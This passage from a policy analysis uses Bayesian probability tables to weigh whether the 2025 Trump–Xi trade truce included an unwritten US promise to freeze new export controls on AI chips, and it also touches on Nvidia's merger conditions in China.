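- According to Conventus Law, Nvidia could apply to have the conditions removed after six years, which would be from spring 2026. There is no public sign of whether it did.
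- Nor do we know whether the violation that the regulator announced in 2025 involved either hidden condition.

The regulator's full decision would answer some of these questions, and Nvidia's correspondence with the regulator might show whether China demanded the promise or Nvidia offered it. The Associated Press reports that Chinese officials had threatened to block the purchase, while Conventus Law wrote in 2020 that the companies had proposed the conditions. Both could be true, because a company that fears a refusal may offer whatever it thinks the regulator wants.

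### The suspected freeze on new controls

The second case begins with a dispute over export controls in autumn 2025. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they owned at least half. China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths. At the end of that month Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea, under which each government would suspend its new measures for a year. Both governments announced those terms.

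Some analysts suspect that the truce also included an unwritten American promise not to impose major new technology controls. They have several grounds:

- In December 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former officials, reported that Washington would not adopt major new export controls, so as to protect the truce.
- The administration's later delay in adding DeepSeek and other Chinese firms to the Entity List had a similar purpose.
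- China had a strong reason to ask for such a promise, since the September rule had taken it by surprise, and its rare earths gave it the leverage to get one.
- Trump would have had a reason to hide it from members of Congress who wanted tighter controls.

All of this also fits an administration that held back without promising anything. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department had been told to avoid tough moves on China during trade talks. That instruction came before the truce, so the truce could not have caused it. The September rule showed that Washington could abandon its restraint whenever it chose. Licensing the H200 fits either explanation, because a government can loosen one control without promising not to tighten another.

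The best evidence against a freeze is the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Renting chips abroad had been an important way for those companies to use hardware they could not import, so the rule was a major new control.

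But the new rule is weaker evidence against a freeze that had already expired than against one still in force. The published suspension of the September 2025 rule was due to last until 9 November 2026. If an unwritten promise of a freeze covered the same year, it expired ten days before the new rule took effect. The calculation therefore needs separate lines for a promise still in force and one that had expired.

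The reports of restraint form a single group, because they all come from officials describing the policy of the same administration.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of reports of restraint | Probability after the reports | Chance of the November rule | Probability after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promise still in force in November 2026 | 10% | 60% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| A promise that had lapsed by then | 10% | 60% | 15% | 30% | 15% |
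| Restraint without a promise | 40% | 60% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| No general restraint | 40% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 20% |

The fourth column is calculated by multiplying the starting probability in each row by the chance of the reports, which gives 6, 6, 24 and 4 points. Dividing each by their total, 40, gives the new probabilities. The last column works the same way. The chance of the rule under a promise still in force is not zero, because Washington might have broken its word or argued that it was only closing a gap in an old control.

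The reports raise the probability that the United States ever made such a promise from 20% to 30%, and the rule lowers it back to 20%. The probability that a promise is still in force falls to 5%. The most likely explanation is that Washington held back for its own reasons and later stopped holding back, at least on remote access to chips.

More reports that officials were told to hold back would not help much, because restraint looks the same from outside whether or not anyone promised it. Even if such reports ruled out the last row, the probability of a promise before the November rule would be only 33%. A reader who collected 20 of them might feel much surer of a secret deal than the evidence justifies.

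### How far the result can move

Readers may choose a different starting probability or disagree about how long a promise would have lasted. This table shows how those choices affect the final probability that the United States made a promise, with the other figures unchanged and the rest of the starting probability split equally between the last two explanations.

| Starting probability of a promise | If it would still have been in force | If either is equally likely | If it would have lapsed |
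|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 27% |
| 40% | 25% | 40% | 50% |

A fair summary is therefore about 20%, with a range from 5% to 50%, which is too uncertain to either report the freeze as fact or dismiss it. The conclusion about the present is firmer, because every estimate of the chance that a promise was still in force in November is 25% or lower, and most are well below that.

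One objection is that a lapsed promise would make the November rule more likely than ordinary restraint would, because officials might have had rules ready. If the chance of the rule after a lapsed promise were 60% instead of 30%, the central result would rise from 20% to 30%. Dated drafts of the rule would help test this, since they might show that officials had finished it months earlier and were waiting for a particular day.

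A clear accusation from Beijing would also be substantial evidence of a promise. After the September 2025 rule, China's Commerce Ministry publicly complained that Washington had introduced a series of restrictions since the Madrid talks. Suppose the ministry now said that the November rule broke a promise made in South Korea. If it would make that accusation in 50% of cases where a promise was still in force and 5% of cases under any other explanation, the probability that there had been a promise would rise from 20% to about 45%. A vaguer complaint about the "spirit" of the truce would be much weaker evidence, since Beijing could make it about any new control.

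If the Commerce Department added DeepSeek and the other firms to the Entity List, that would be further evidence that no freeze was in force, but it would reveal little about whether one had existed earlier. The best evidence would be an internal document giving the reason for holding back. A memo citing a commitment to China would point to a promise, while one citing only the risk of Chinese retaliation would point to restraint. Congress could ask for such a memo, as it did for the H200 licensing files.
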